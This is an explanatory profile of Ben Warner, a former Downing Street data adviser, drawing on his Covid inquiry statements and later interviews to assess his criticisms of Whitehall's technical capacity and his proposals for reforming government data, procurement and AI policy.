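# Ben Warner on state capacity and Whitehall's readiness for advanced AI

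## Who Ben Warner is and where his views are recorded

Ben Warner, a British physicist and data scientist who advised the prime minister from 2019 to 2021, argues that the British state has too few technical people where it makes decisions and that its ambitions for artificial intelligence are too small.

Both complaints are about state capacity, meaning a government's ability to do what it decides to do, which depends on its people, information, money and organisation. Warner directs them at Whitehall, the ministries and senior civil service of the UK's central government, and mostly at the bodies at its centre. Number 10 Downing Street is the prime minister's office, the Cabinet Office coordinates the other departments, and the Treasury controls their budgets. Warner worked in Number 10 for seventeen months, most of them during the Covid-19 pandemic. His public statements since then appear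 in inquiry evidence, a think-tank report and a few trade interviews, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

### From physics to polling

Warner gave the fullest account of his career in *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (2023), his evidence to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. He took a physics degree at Oxford and a doctorate at University College London, where he used a scanning tunnelling microscope to study how a surface affects the magnetism of single molecules. In September 2015 he went to Faculty, an AI company then known as ASI Data Science, which his brother Marc had co-founded. He planned to learn machine learning and take it back to physics, but he stayed and led a data science team from 2016. In Kay-McClean's interview *How I work*, he told the trade magazine Research Live that he had found problems about human behaviour more interesting.

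While at the company, he also worked as a data science consultant for Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union in the 2016 referendum. LSE, the London university where he holds a visiting post until February 2028, describes him on its website as the "architect of the data and marketing strategy". In his inquiry statement, he claims only the consultancy. The smaller claim is safer because he signed the statement knowing that a false one could bring legal proceedings.

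Before he joined the government, Warner advised public bodies and large companies on AI at Faculty and helped to write *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*. The Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service (GDS), the central body for the government's digital work, published the guide. Gill and Shepley (2023) date it to mid-2019 in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*. In September 2019 Warner moved to Hanbury Strategy to work on polling. According to his LSE profile and The Marketing Society's speaker biography, *Dr Ben Warner*, his team's model came within one seat of the result of the December 2019 general election.

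### A data scientist in a political post

Warner started at Number 10 on 13 December 2019, the day after that election. Dominic Cummings, then senior adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, had suggested that he work there because he thought Number 10 needed more expertise in digital technology, data and analysis.

Warner was an unusual special adviser. Special advisers are temporary civil servants who advise ministers and are exempt from the usual recruitment and impartiality rules. Most do policy or communications work with a political element. Warner belonged to no party and told the inquiry that he had no expertise in Westminster politics. He said he was given the post mainly because Number 10 could appoint a special adviser quickly and easily. It also let him report directly to Cummings and work across departments. He was also meant to improve Number 10's use of polling, but the pandemic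 took priority. Officials noticed the mismatch and tried in February 2020 to move him to the grade of "expert adviser". He objected because the change would affect his pay and the new amount was unknown, and the move never happened.

Cummings recruited Warner because he believed the centre of government lacked technical skill, so Warner was not a disinterested observer of that problem. But his appointment is also slight evidence that the problem existed, because the easiest way to bring a data scientist into the prime minister's office was through a job meant for political aides.

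Warner's remit was "data". He told the inquiry that officials used the word for at least three things: records, the analysis of those records, and the infrastructure that carries both to the people who use them. A colleague who said that Warner "led on data" could have meant any of these. Because of his scientific background, he also worked on policy, including data protection and the creation of ARIA, a new research funding agency. In January 2020 he spent much of his time checking the analysis behind the decision on High Speed 2, a planned railway. From 13 February he attended almost all meetings of SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, as an observer. SAGE gives the government scientific advice in a crisis.

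Warner had little formal power. His official title was Chief Adviser to the Prime Minister on Digital and Data, but he learned of it only in early 2021, from the personnel department, and never used it. In *Second Witness Statement of Ben Warner (Module 9)* (2025), he said that he had no direct "levers" over the Treasury or the business department and worked with both through influence and advice. His account is therefore best read as that of a witness to what the centre of government could and could not do, not of someone who ran a large part of it.

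He reported to Cummings for a year and then to Dan Rosenfield, the prime minister's chief of staff. During that time he helped found 10DS, the data science team in Number 10. He left on 18 May 2021. He said he had met most of his initial goals and brought in good people, and feared that if he stayed he would become either a friction or a crutch to them.

### Electric Twin and its interest in government

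In 2023 Warner co-founded Electric Twin with Alex Cooper, who had directed mass testing for the health department during the pandemic. The company sells "synthetic audiences", which use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and real data about people to simulate how a given population would answer a question or react to a proposal. Clients can test a message or policy in seconds instead of commissioning a survey.

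*Permission to go*, a July 2026 interview with Warner in the trade publication Government Transformation, put the accuracy of these simulations at 96 per cent and their speed at 100,000 times that of a survey. The article does not explain what the 96 per cent measures or who measured it, so for now it is a marketing claim. Tech.eu's *Electric Twin expands AI audience platform with $14M round* (2026) reported total funding of $14 million, with the venture capital firm Atomico leading the latest round and the American investor Marc Andreessen among the individual backers.

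Warner would like the government as a customer. "I really desperately want to be able to help government," he told Government Transformation, and he suggested that the energy department and the Treasury could use synthetic audiences to test policies before announcing them. He also complained that it is hard to sell to Whitehall. Suppliers must first get onto approved lists, called procurement frameworks, and he said "there's almost a whole industry just to get in". Simplify's *Electric Twin*, a company profile that carries a UK Tech News report of 11 June 2026, records that Simon Case joined the company's ethics board. Case was cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, from 2020 to 2024, and Warner had worked with him in Downing Street.

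When Warner says that officials decide with too little evidence about the public, or that procurement rules get in the way, he is describing obstacles to his own firm's sales. He may still be right. He made the first complaint in government emails in 2020, three years before the firm existed, and the inquiry has those emails. But he had come to government from Faculty, which sold AI services to the public sector. His 2026 remarks on procurement have no similar record from before he founded the firm, so they deserve more caution.

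### The public record

The 2023 inquiry statement is the strongest evidence of his views. It runs to 81 pages and cites more than two hundred exhibits, many of them his own emails and notes from the time. Warner signed a statement of truth on 8 September 2023 (the cover is dated 10 November) rather than swearing an oath, and he could face proceedings if he made a false statement without honestly believing it. The closing reflections rest mainly on papers he wrote while still in government, so they show what he thought in 2020 and 2021 as well as what he thought later.

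Warner noted several limitations of his statement. Number 10 could not recover his emails from 30 September to 16 November 2020, a period that includes the run-up to the second national lockdown. His notebooks mix what others said with his own passing thoughts. He also warned that the statement focuses on problems, because solving them was his job, and includes little about the many capable officials who helped. It is therefore good evidence of what one well-placed adviser saw go wrong, but not of how often things went right.

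The second statement, which he dated 13 October 2025, concerns the government's economic response to the pandemic and covers skills in the Treasury and the Cabinet Office in more detail than the first. Large parts of its biographical section repeat the first statement almost word for word, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In 2023 Warner placed GDS in the Cabinet Office when he arrived, but in 2025 he wrote that it started in the culture department and moved to the Cabinet Office later. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reminder that he was recalling events from several years before.

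The Institute for Government, a think tank, published *Power with purpose* in March 2024. Its Commission on the Centre of Government found that Number 10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury were not up to the challenges facing the country. The Institute for Government's *Commissioners* lists Warner as a member, alongside former ministers, senior officials and academics. The report's named authors are Thomas, Clyne and Urban (2024), and it drew on a year of research and many witnesses. A notice of the report from the defence think tank RUSI, whose director was on the commission, describes the sixteen commissioners as "providing advice and insights". Warner's membership publicly associated him with the commission, but it does not show that he agreed with each of the seven recommendations or proposed any of them.

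The July 2026 interview with Government Transformation is weaker evidence, but it is indispensable because Warner talks directly about the government's AI programmes. The article is friendly, quotes him only briefly and cites no supporting documents, and he has something to sell. The quotations do establish what he was willing to say in public that summer.

The interview also came while Whitehall was being reorganised. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was created in 2023, and a year later the incoming Labour government moved GDS into it from the Cabinet Office, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. In July 2026, just after the interview, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that DSIT would be broken up. GDS was to go to the culture department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact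 sheet*. AI policy was to go to the Cabinet Office, and MLex reported plans for a new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

The two remaining sources are less substantial. The Research Live interview is undated, but its article number places it in 2026. It is mostly about his working life, with a few remarks on how capable AI tools have become. *From No.10 to Next-Gen AI*, an undated episode of The Business of AI, a podcast from the AI trade association UKAI, covers his career, his company and what its show notes call "the UK's broader AI opportunity". The episode title misnames him as Ben Turner, which may make it harder to find.

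### Ben Warner and Marc Warner

A more serious risk is confusing Ben with his brother Marc, who also holds a physics doctorate from University College London, worked on the pandemic response, and talks about AI and the British state. A podcast of 30 April 2025 is titled *Marc Warner on AI, State Capacity, and Britain's Technological Future*, which could also describe Ben's concerns. The brothers sometimes attended the same meetings. Marc's statement to the inquiry describes one on 14 March 2020, at which Ben and Cummings briefed the prime minister on the dangers of a "herd immunity" strategy. Marc was there because Faculty was working for the health service. He wrote that civil service policy did not treat the family tie as a conflict of interest, and that he formally disclosed the relationship on 1 April 2020.

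Marc has been outspoken about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. In June 2023, when he sat on the government's AI Council, he said that AGI needed strict rules of its own. He recommended limits on computing power and perhaps a ban on algorithms above a certain level of complexity or capability, and said governments, not technology companies, should make the decision, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Government AI Council member calls for artificial general intelligence regulation* (2023). That November, in a public lecture at Gresham College in London, *Human Led Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that he knew of no scientific reason why a machine could not surpass human intelligence, and that people could switch such a machine off only if they deliberately designed it that way.

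He has also commented on the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government presented to Parliament that same month in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute studies the risks of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on *Why I joined AISI*, an essay by Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Marc Warner thought the institute should set standards for others to follow and not try to test every model itself.

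These are Marc's positions. Ben may share some of them, since the brothers have worked together and have backgrounds in the same area of physics, but being brothers is not evidence that they agree. Ben mentions neither AGI nor the institute in his interviews with Research Live and Government Transformation.

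## What Covid showed Warner about the state's technical capacity

Warner bases his criticism of Whitehall mainly on what he saw during the pandemic. He told the inquiry that the response "reflected the current capacity of the State", by which he meant its everyday capacity.

According to Warner, the centre of government had almost no technical specialists in December 2019. Covid then made the government's performance visible to the public, because infections and deaths showed within weeks whether a decision had worked, whereas most policies take years to produce clear results. The poor results therefore exposed how the state normally performs. Warner thought that if the country went through Covid again, it would make different mistakes, but the overall level of response "would be almost the same". His argument implies, though he does not say so, that any problem that needs fast quantitative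 work from the centre should expose the same weakness.

### The gap at the centre

When Warner arrived, Number 10 had no specialists in science, analysis, data or technology. Some officials worked on policy in those fields, and an IT team ran the computers, but nobody there could build a data tool. Warner saw this for himself, and he thought the Treasury and the Cabinet Office had the same gap. He explained in 2025 that he had judged those two by the work they produced and the questions people asked in meetings.

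Because of the lack of software engineers, analysts put together data packs by hand and sent documents round by email. Nobody had time to automate the work, so analysts repeated it every day.

Warner was hardest on the Treasury. He credited it with strong policy officials but found it "severely limited" in science, advanced analytics, technology and data. He thought it contributed less than any other department to cross-government work on data. He believed it had no chief technology or data officer, and during Covid it borrowed a data scientist from the business department. He wrote that the biggest absence of the pandemic was economic modelling in decisions.

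In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023), Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said her staff tracked the economy through card spending, restaurant bookings and travel apps, and used data on where parents worked to estimate the effect of closing schools. They never produced a single estimate of lockdown's economic cost because nobody knew how people would have behaved without a lockdown, which is a defensible choice. The Treasury also built "epi-macro" models, which join a model of the epidemic to a model of the economy, but Lombardelli said they were not much use for choosing restrictions.

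Warner did not think he had seen such a model from any department. Robert Harrison, who ran analysis for the Covid-19 Taskforce, the unit coordinating the response, from October 2020, had not seen one either. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he learned of the Treasury's 2020 model only while preparing to testify. He also recalled that the Treasury refused to share the workings behind its estimate that compulsory home working would cost an extra £11–18 billion a year, so he removed the figure from a briefing. In some cases where Warner thought the skill was missing, the Treasury had probably done the analysis and not shared it. Either problem would have left a prime minister just as badly informed, but hiring data scientists would not make the Treasury share its work.

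Warner also contributed to this gap. In June 2020 he chaired a discussion with economists about bringing health and economic evidence together. There was some support for an economic version of SAGE, and Lombardelli wrote in an email afterwards that Warner would follow it up. She told the inquiry that nothing came of the discussion.

Better evidence for his complaint comes from the "toy model", a very simple epidemic model that ministers and officials could run with their own assumptions. Number 10 asked for one in January 2021. Warner objected that even the specialists' large models struggled with the real world, and that a simple one would mislead people. He wanted a modeller to talk ministers through the results instead. Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, checked the model and later found that the Treasury had altered it. In an email that counsel read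 out at Lombardelli's hearing, she complained that the Treasury had earlier failed to spot "egregious errors" and said she had no confidence in its ability to adapt even a simple model.

Harrison said the model was never meant to inform decisions. Warner had heard the same assurance several times but thought people were using the model to inform decisions anyway. He stressed that he was not accusing officials of misleading the chancellor. The episode is good evidence that the Treasury lacked expertise in epidemiology, which is not a finance ministry's subject, but weaker evidence about its skill with data in general.

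### Exercise Nimbus

On 12 February 2020 Warner watched ministers rehearse a severe pandemic in Exercise Nimbus, which was set on 14 April. The briefing used the "reasonable worst case", a bad but plausible planning scenario, and forecast 840,000 deaths over 16 weeks. Its graph showed cases rising to a single peak in May and then falling.

Warner reads that graph as evidence of the government's strategy. Mitigation slows the spread of a disease without necessarily stopping it, which makes the peak lower and later. Suppression reverses the growth, brings infections down to a low level and keeps them there. The shape of the curve helps to tell the two apart because cases don't start falling without a cause. They rise while R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above one, and fall when it is below one. Restrictions can lower R, and so can immunity from a vaccine or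 from infection. In the simplest models, if each case would infect three people at the start, growth stops once two-thirds of the population is immune.

A single large peak with 840,000 deaths suggests that the virus was running out of people to infect. With no vaccine in early 2020, a government that planned to suppress the virus would have expected cases to peak at a far lower level, fall soon after it imposed a lockdown, and climb again whenever it relaxed the rules. Warner drew this alternative in Number 10 on 13 March as a wiggly line below the capacity of the health service.

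The rest of the exercise fits his reading. Ministers practised decisions about healthcare and managing deaths. If the plan had been suppression, they would have needed to discuss testing, contact tracing and vaccines, and the exercise would have been set in February or early March, when they still had time to decide on a lockdown.

Officials hold worst-case exercises to show ministers how bad things could get, so a scenario in which control has failed does not prove that they planned to let it fail. Warner admits that he worked out what the graph meant with hindsight. At the time he mainly took in the scale of the threat and felt that the exercise had not seriously tested the government's plans.

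Later documents support his interpretation. The measures in a SAGE paper of 3 March did not include closing pubs or telling the general population to stay at home. Slides for the government's emergency committee on 12 March again showed one peak and offered no suppression option. The first suppression modelling Warner knew of, by Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, reached the government's chief scientific and medical advisers on 15 March.

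His brother Marc had a similar impression. He thought nobody had thoroughly questioned the assumptions behind the strategy, and he remembered a printed briefing that gave the virus's doubling time as six or seven days when the data pointed to two or three. But the brothers discussed the strategy at the time and wrote a paper on it together, so Marc's account is not independent support for Ben's.

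That paper, written with the epidemiologist Laura Pimpin, compared the forecast number of patients with the number of hospital beds. Even with the best combination of measures then under discussion, hospitals would fill within a month and be 200,000 beds short at the peak. Official planning assumed that 80 per cent of people would catch the virus and 1 per cent of those would die. Warner pointed out that the death rate would jump once hospitals were full, because patients with Covid, heart attacks or strokes would go untreated. At a SAGE meeting on 13 March, the behavioural scientist David Halpern wrote "We are not ready" on a piece of paper. Warner crossed out the last two words and wrote an expletive, the Jersey Evening Post reported. The next day he and Cummings made the case for suppression to the prime minister.

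None of this needed advanced mathematics, and SAGE had plenty of people who could do it. The centre of government lacked someone to ask early enough whether hospitals could cope with the planned peak. Warner did not ask early enough either. His notes from 5 March, when he had been in Number 10 for twelve weeks, show him worrying that suppression might push the peak into winter, a standard argument for mitigation. Perhaps one specialist, who had spent much of January working on a railway project, was too few. Technical people may also be as likely as anyone to accept an assumption that everyone around them shares.

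### September 2020: how many, but not where

By September the government could measure infections very well. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) was testing a random sample of the population, so its estimate did not rise just because more people were taking tests. Warner believes he suggested the survey, and he calls it "the gold standard globally". His notes from late September record about one person in 2,000 infected in early August, one in 1,500 in early September, and then a doubling within a week, from one in 1,000 to one in 500.

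Ministers could not tell from the survey where people were catching the virus. If infections double while offices, pubs, schools and trains are all open, the total does not show how much each contributed. If the government then closes several at once and infections fall, it cannot tell which closure worked. Warner wrote in his notebook that the government was "not smart enough to be precise".

One way to find out is backward tracing, which looks for the place where a known case caught the virus and for others who caught it there. The British system mostly traced forward, to people the case might have infected since. In the spring, Warner had pressed the new Joint Biosecurity Centre, which monitored outbreaks, to build backward tracing, but the centre's July plans still did not include it. The contact-tracing app could not do the job either, because the Apple and Google system it used did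 not let the government collect locations. Another method, proposed in a SAGE paper, was to compare a large sample of infected people with similar people from the community every week or two and see how their activities differed. Over the summer the government had cancelled a large population survey.

In February 2021 Warner helped to arrange a meeting of senior officials and scientists to review a year of analysis. The first items on the agenda were still which restrictions worked and where transmission happened, and he did not think the government ever properly answered either question. He accepted that the problem was "inherently hard and uncertain". A fairer criticism is that officials relied on the data they already had and were slow to commission studies that might have helped.

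Warner told colleagues that the team deciding how to use Covid tests was "staffed as a Whitehall policy team", although its problem was technical. He gave the example of care homes, where staff took an accurate test once a week and could wait four days for the result. He asked whether a quick test every other day would do better, even if it caught only half of infections.

Simple arithmetic suggests that it would. Suppose an infection can start on any day, is detectable at once, and has an even chance of showing up on each quick test. The quick tests find it after three days on average, one day waiting for the first test and two more because half of the tests miss. The weekly test takes seven and a half days on average, three and a half waiting for the test and four waiting for the result. This calculation is simplified, since a test that misses a case once may well miss it again, but a team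 with the right skills would have started with something like it. Warner acknowledged that the team had also lacked a clear objective, which was not its fault.

### Skills, and where they sit

The gap in technical skills that Warner found in Number 10 was partly a problem of distribution. He later conceded that the civil service as a whole may have had enough capability during Covid but could not access it or move it to the most urgent problems. Harrison similarly said that the government employs many thousands of analysts and needs above all to make them work together. There were also real shortages, particularly of software engineers and of technical staff at the Joint Biosecurity Centre.

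Warner also distinguished data, such as the number of positive tests on a dashboard, from insight, which is a judgement about what the numbers mean and how far to trust them. He thought ministers too often received thick packs of charts when they needed a few tested statements. He wanted regularly updated "consensus statements" like those produced by SPI-M, the SAGE subgroup on modelling.

Warner also complained that government analysis "acts like a law firm", in that analysts give advice when asked and leave the decision to others. He admitted this is useful when, for instance, a minister needs to know whether a statistic is sound enough to give Parliament. But he also wanted quantitative people to help make decisions, and in April 2020 he had criticised the taskforce for separating policy from analysis.

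Harrison disagreed. He came from national security, where officials strengthened that separation after the Iraq war, and he gave up some policy duties to apply it to Covid. His analysts produced a page of key judgements, stated their confidence in them and made no recommendations. But he shared Warner's worry about status, since analysts in domestic departments felt like service providers to their policy colleagues. The two men differ over whether the greater danger is that analysts who stand apart may answer the wrong question or that those who help to choose a policy may start to defend it.

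Warner's own experience shows the second danger. On 29 October 2020 he made three slides to argue for a second lockdown, using a graph of projected deaths from an SPI-M working paper. Two days later McLean told him that newer data implied a lower peak, and he told the prime minister that the peak might be about half as high. He left Number 10 believing that nobody would show the graph in public, but it appeared at the press conference. He still thinks the lockdown was right, but concedes that the graph may have created "a false confidence". In 2025 he gave a similar warning about epi-macro models, which combine epidemiology and macroeconomics, both hard to forecast.

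### Was Covid a fair test, and would a rerun go the same way?

The most doubtful part of the argument is that Covid showed the state's normal capacity. In *Witness Statement of Simon Case*, Case (2023) called the pandemic the country's biggest peacetime challenge in a century. When Case returned to government in April 2020, the prime minister was in hospital and exhausted teams were struggling with poor data collection. A bad performance under those conditions might be weak evidence of how the state performs in an ordinary year.

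But several of the faults predated Covid, and on these points Warner's view holds up well. Harrison was surprised that domestic policy had no counterpart to the Joint Intelligence Committee, which gives ministers a single agreed assessment on national security. He also said that the Treasury's reluctance to share reflected normal practice in Whitehall.

Warner's claim about a rerun is harder to judge, though autumn 2020 was close to a test of it. Infections were rising, and Warner noted SAGE's view that "this is late February". The government now had far more tests and a good survey, but it relied on local restrictions that failed to bring infections down, and it locked the country down again in November. It made different mistakes but again acted late, much as Warner's theory predicts.

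Accounts of the following months are more favourable. Harrison said that by the spring of 2021 ministers were working from much better analysis, and that they made better decisions in the second half of the pandemic than in the first. Case also thought that the government had learned and adapted. Harrison was judging a system he had built, but Warner agreed that analysts got better at working together and regarded Harrison's appointment as the key step. So the standard of analysis could rise within a year, but the improvement may not have lasted. The taskforce had 100 to 130 analysts, and Harrison believed that its permanent successor, the Joint Data and Analysis Centre, had about 35, with less independence than he had recommended.

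The results of a response are also an imperfect measure of its quality. The inquiry found that locking down on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the government did, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, a reduction of 48 per cent, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The figure comes from modelling by Ferguson's team, and the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the inquiry treated speculation as fact. If the estimate is even roughly right, the same state with the same staff could have had far fewer deaths that spring. Capacity still affected the timing, because Ferguson's modelling of suppression reached the chief advisers only on 15 March.

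Warner thought that Covid was probably the "high-water mark" of the government's use of science and data, which would make the outlook for other technical problems worse. But by his own evidence, capacity varied widely across government. The ONS built an excellent survey in a few months, and the business department had one of the more mature data science teams in government. According to Harrison, the national security system already did much of what domestic policy lacked. The weakness Warner describes is most likely to return where a problem crosses departments and no capable institution is responsible for it. How well the government handled a new technical problem, including AI, would depend a good deal on who in government was given it.

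## What Warner would change in government

Warner wants technical specialists to work beside the people who make decisions, with the money and authority to act on what they find. Some of his remedies come from papers he wrote in Number 10 and later gave to the inquiry, and others from his July 2026 interview. The remedies depend on each other more than he acknowledges. Giving officials more freedom to spend may waste money if they cannot judge suppliers, and bringing in specialists who can may change very little unless they also have a say over spending.

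### Specialists close to decisions

Warner told Government Transformation that he founded 10DS to make Downing Street "a more intelligent customer around technology, data and analytics". An intelligent customer has enough in-house expertise to judge what suppliers and experts offer, so it can ask better questions and spot an inflated quote or a weak assumption in a model. Warner also wanted the team to be a "trusted translator". Officials could discuss a hard problem in full technical detail with people whom both they and Number 10 trusted, and those people could then explain it to Number 10.

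Warner told the inquiry that the team began in 2020 with staff on loan from the prime minister's implementation unit, the ONS and elsewhere, and that it placed people inside other teams. Ben Henshall helped the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which coordinates emergency response, to develop the Covid dashboard. Catherine Cutts, a data scientist seconded from the private sector, worked with the Covid-19 Taskforce's analysts.

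By June 2020 Warner had decided that a civil servant should run 10DS. He thought officials would not rely on the team, or expect it to last, until one did. He also believed that a senior official had felt unable to give him work because he was a special adviser. Number 10 appointed Laura Gilbert that September, and Warner moved to wider work across government so that she could follow her own plans. She therefore deserves much of the credit for what 10DS became.

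Gilbert later ran the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for the public sector, and left at the start of 2025. That year she said in Computing's *Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent* that "not enough technical people work in the civil service." She thought officials therefore understood neither technology nor the people who build it. She is a well-placed second source on the shortage, but not a fully independent one, because she led the team Warner had founded and now works for organisations that want to build AI tools for governments.

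Warner also proposed a small digital and data team for the Treasury, to bring in the right data and make the department a more intelligent customer. In *Witness Statement of James Benford*, Benford (2025) says that when he took over the Treasury's Economics Group in November 2020, the department had a working cloud data platform and a community of staff who could code, but no strategy for using them and no team to lead the work. After a review, the Treasury created a data science hub that grew to about 12 people. The department had around 400 analysts, so the hub added few extra staff. It was useful mainly because it automated routine work for everyone else, much as Warner had hoped.

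But the hub came late. Benford told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that, as he recalled, the Treasury hired its first chief data officer towards the end of 2022, after the worst of the pandemic. His evidence also suggests that Warner underrated what the department could already do. Before the hub existed, Treasury analysts estimated what the different tiers of local restrictions cost the economy. They had no regional GDP figures, so they used Google data on people's movements. They worked out how movement was related to GDP, compared regions under lighter and heavier restrictions, and converted the difference in movement into lost output. This was skilled work, though the method was imperfect because people in badly hit areas may have stayed at home anyway.

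Warner's third proposal for specialists, in a note called *Six Projects to Transform Whitehall*, was a reserve that the government could move to urgent problems. It was meant to fix the uneven distribution of skills he saw during Covid. The Covid-19 Taskforce had to improvise such a reserve. Harrison said his staff came from perhaps 30 or 40 departments and agencies, partly because the taskforce asked to borrow them and partly because people volunteered. He thought the mixture helped them challenge each other. The new way of working still took until the winter of 2020–21 to settle, and a standing reserve might have saved some of that time.

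The specialists would have to be moved from other work or kept in reserve. Benford said that everyone in his group was working at full capacity during the pandemic, so moving analysts to one problem would have left another uncovered. A reserve with no other duties would avoid this, but it would cost money in quiet years, and its members might not know the subject when a crisis came. For comparison, Harrison proposed a larger permanent analysis unit at the centre, with perhaps 100 more analysts than it has now, and put the cost at £18.2 million. He thought that the most important part of his plan, getting departments to agree on the evidence, would cost nothing.

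### Permission to act

In the 2026 interview, Warner argued that the government should back its capable officials and stop adding delivery units and "another process to check on processes". In his view, good officials often know what needs doing but lose time winning approval from people who don't bear the consequences of delay. He argued similarly in his 2023 statement that the civil service already had excellent people, and that reformers should invest in them and remove whatever blocked them.

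His example is the Number 10 Innovation Fellowship, which brings technical people into government temporarily. It was a pilot of about eight people when he was there. He thinks it works because it takes very good people and gives them a title that everyone else reads as "you have permission to go".

Mulgrew (2026), the official who runs the programme, writes in *Rewiring the State* that it now accepts about 0.7 to 0.8 per cent of applicants. Fellows have Number 10's backing to enter departments and the freedom to pursue problems they find there. They are also paid close to market rates and selected through a process designed to test technical ability. Any of these could explain good results, so the fellowship is weak evidence of what permission alone would do for an ordinary official. It is also an odd example of what Warner calls "backing our own people", because the fellows now all come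 from outside government.

Today 10DS builds small tools alongside the officials who will use them, usually within a couple of weeks, and sends engineers into departments for longer on harder problems. One tool simulates how changes to Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, would affect household finances. Another tests departments' progress reports, for example by checking whether a department is habitually too optimistic. This way of working has also spread within government. Fellows made up much of the Incubator for AI's original technical team, and a former fellow founded the Ministry of Justice's AI team, whose engineers work alongside prison staff.

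Mulgrew's clearest example of a saving is a tool for analysing the statute book. The Cabinet Office was preparing to pay outside lawyers £1.5 million to review the whole statute book, and new laws would have made their work out of date before they finished. Instead, one engineer spent a couple of weeks with the in-house lawyers and built a tool they could rerun whenever the law changed. An intelligent customer should be able to make savings like this because it can recognise when it does not need to buy.

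Still, avoiding the £1.5 million legal bill counts as a saving only if the tool's analysis is good enough to replace the lawyers'. Mulgrew was also recruiting, and ended the talk by inviting the audience to apply. The published summary gives no headcount for 10DS or the fellowship and cites no outside evaluation of their work. Mulgrew called the programme an early experiment.

Warner wants the fellowship's special conditions to become normal across government, because he thinks the model is spreading too slowly through fellows who stay and start their own teams. Extending the conditions that widely would make accountability a much bigger problem. Mulgrew accepts that some of the obstacles exist for good reasons, since public bodies answer to Parliament and the public. Ministers can probably tolerate a few failures by a small team they know well, but thousands of officials skipping the same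 approvals would be harder to defend.

Warner's argument is most convincing against checks that delay a decision without improving it, but his own experience shows that some checks are worth having. In April 2021 he helped to arrange a "challenge session" on an app that would prove a person's Covid status. People from outside the project pointed out that scanning a code for every person would cause long delays at borders and large events, and the developers added a simple green tick. The session gave the team this criticism without adding another approval step. Warner also tried adding a layer himself that year, a senior steering group for analysis called "Covid-A", but was unsure when he left whether it had worked.

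Gilbert's approach suggests how government could require fewer approvals in advance and keep control through more scrutiny afterwards. She thinks technical officials should build a basic version of a tool and show that it is useful, rather than wait for the system to agree, which will take too long. But at the Incubator she also encouraged engineers to write publicly about what they were doing and why. The team published its code and was prepared to close projects that failed to deliver.

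### Buying evidence and technology

Warner told Government Transformation that the procurement rules show how little the government now trusts its officials to spend money well. In the first lockdown his team used emergency rules to buy survey data on how the public was behaving, but by the second and third lockdowns it could no longer do so. He met the same problem on the prime minister's ten-point plan for a green industrial revolution. There was no survey data on many questions, and officials said there was no time to get any.

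Number 10 wanted the lockdown polling to show whether people would keep obeying the order to stay at home. Warner also used the results to compare how closely different groups followed the rules with how vulnerable they were to the disease. Younger men complied much less than others, but few of them were likely to need a hospital bed. He concluded that messages aimed at groups such as men of 45 to 55 without a degree might do more to relieve the health service.

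Warner has a commercial interest here, but he was complaining about speed before he started his company. In an October 2020 review of the government's Covid analysis, he wrote that spending decisions and procurement were causing friction. He told the inquiry in 2025 about two separate delays. Nobody clearly had the authority to approve a large new study, such as one on where people were catching the virus, and once a purchase was approved, buying took too long. Looser procurement rules would fix only the second delay. There is no similarly early record of his objection to approved supplier lists.

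The first-lockdown polling is also an awkward example for him because its procurement later went to judicial review, as he acknowledged in his 2023 statement. In a judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Rules on competition and record-keeping let officials show that they did not overpay or favour people they knew, and trust cannot replace that evidence, especially when the money is public.

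Gilbert told Computing that procurement goes wrong because the officials who buy large IT systems often do not understand them, so suppliers can charge several times the real cost while layers of subcontractors each take a share. She wants people who have built such systems to help write contracts that cap the price and require delivery in stages. If she is right, giving officials more freedom before they have technical help could increase the waste. A safer version of Warner's proposal would let teams with their own specialists buy small studies quickly, up to a fixed sum, and publish the contracts afterwards.

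### Where technology should sit

Warner's last remedy concerns the structure of government. He called the transfer of GDS to DSIT "a mistake" because technology "shouldn't sit in a small department with no levers of power". When he joined Number 10, GDS had one such lever in its "spend controls", which it used to oversee other departments' technology projects. But these controls are also a central check on how departments use their budgets, so this remedy conflicts with his wish for fewer checks.

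He also said that "splitting innovation away from the problem is a mistake" and that technology belongs at the centre of government. These aims can conflict too, because departments are responsible for most problems. The Ministry of Justice, for example, is responsible for prisons. 10DS avoids this conflict by employing engineers at the centre and lending them out.

Leadership and recruitment may matter at least as much to a team's technical strength as its place in the structure of government. The Treasury has more levers than any other department, yet Warner told the inquiry that it was the least receptive to his help. He went to the business department to learn how to build a data science team, and credited its success to two good leaders, Mike Keoghan and Luke Perera. Although DSIT was weak, it housed the AI Security Institute.

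The 2024 Commission on the Centre of Government, on which Warner sat, focused on structure. The Institute for Government recommended that a new government agree its priorities at the start of a parliament and that a small committee of senior ministers steer them. A new first secretary of state would oversee delivery of the priorities and take ministerial responsibility for the civil service. Number 10 and the Cabinet Office would become a Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a separate Department for the Civil Service. A new law and a board would hold the civil service's leaders to account for reform, and different people would serve as cabinet secretary and head of the civil service. The centre would share a single process for strategy, budgets and performance, which would weaken the Treasury's dominance.

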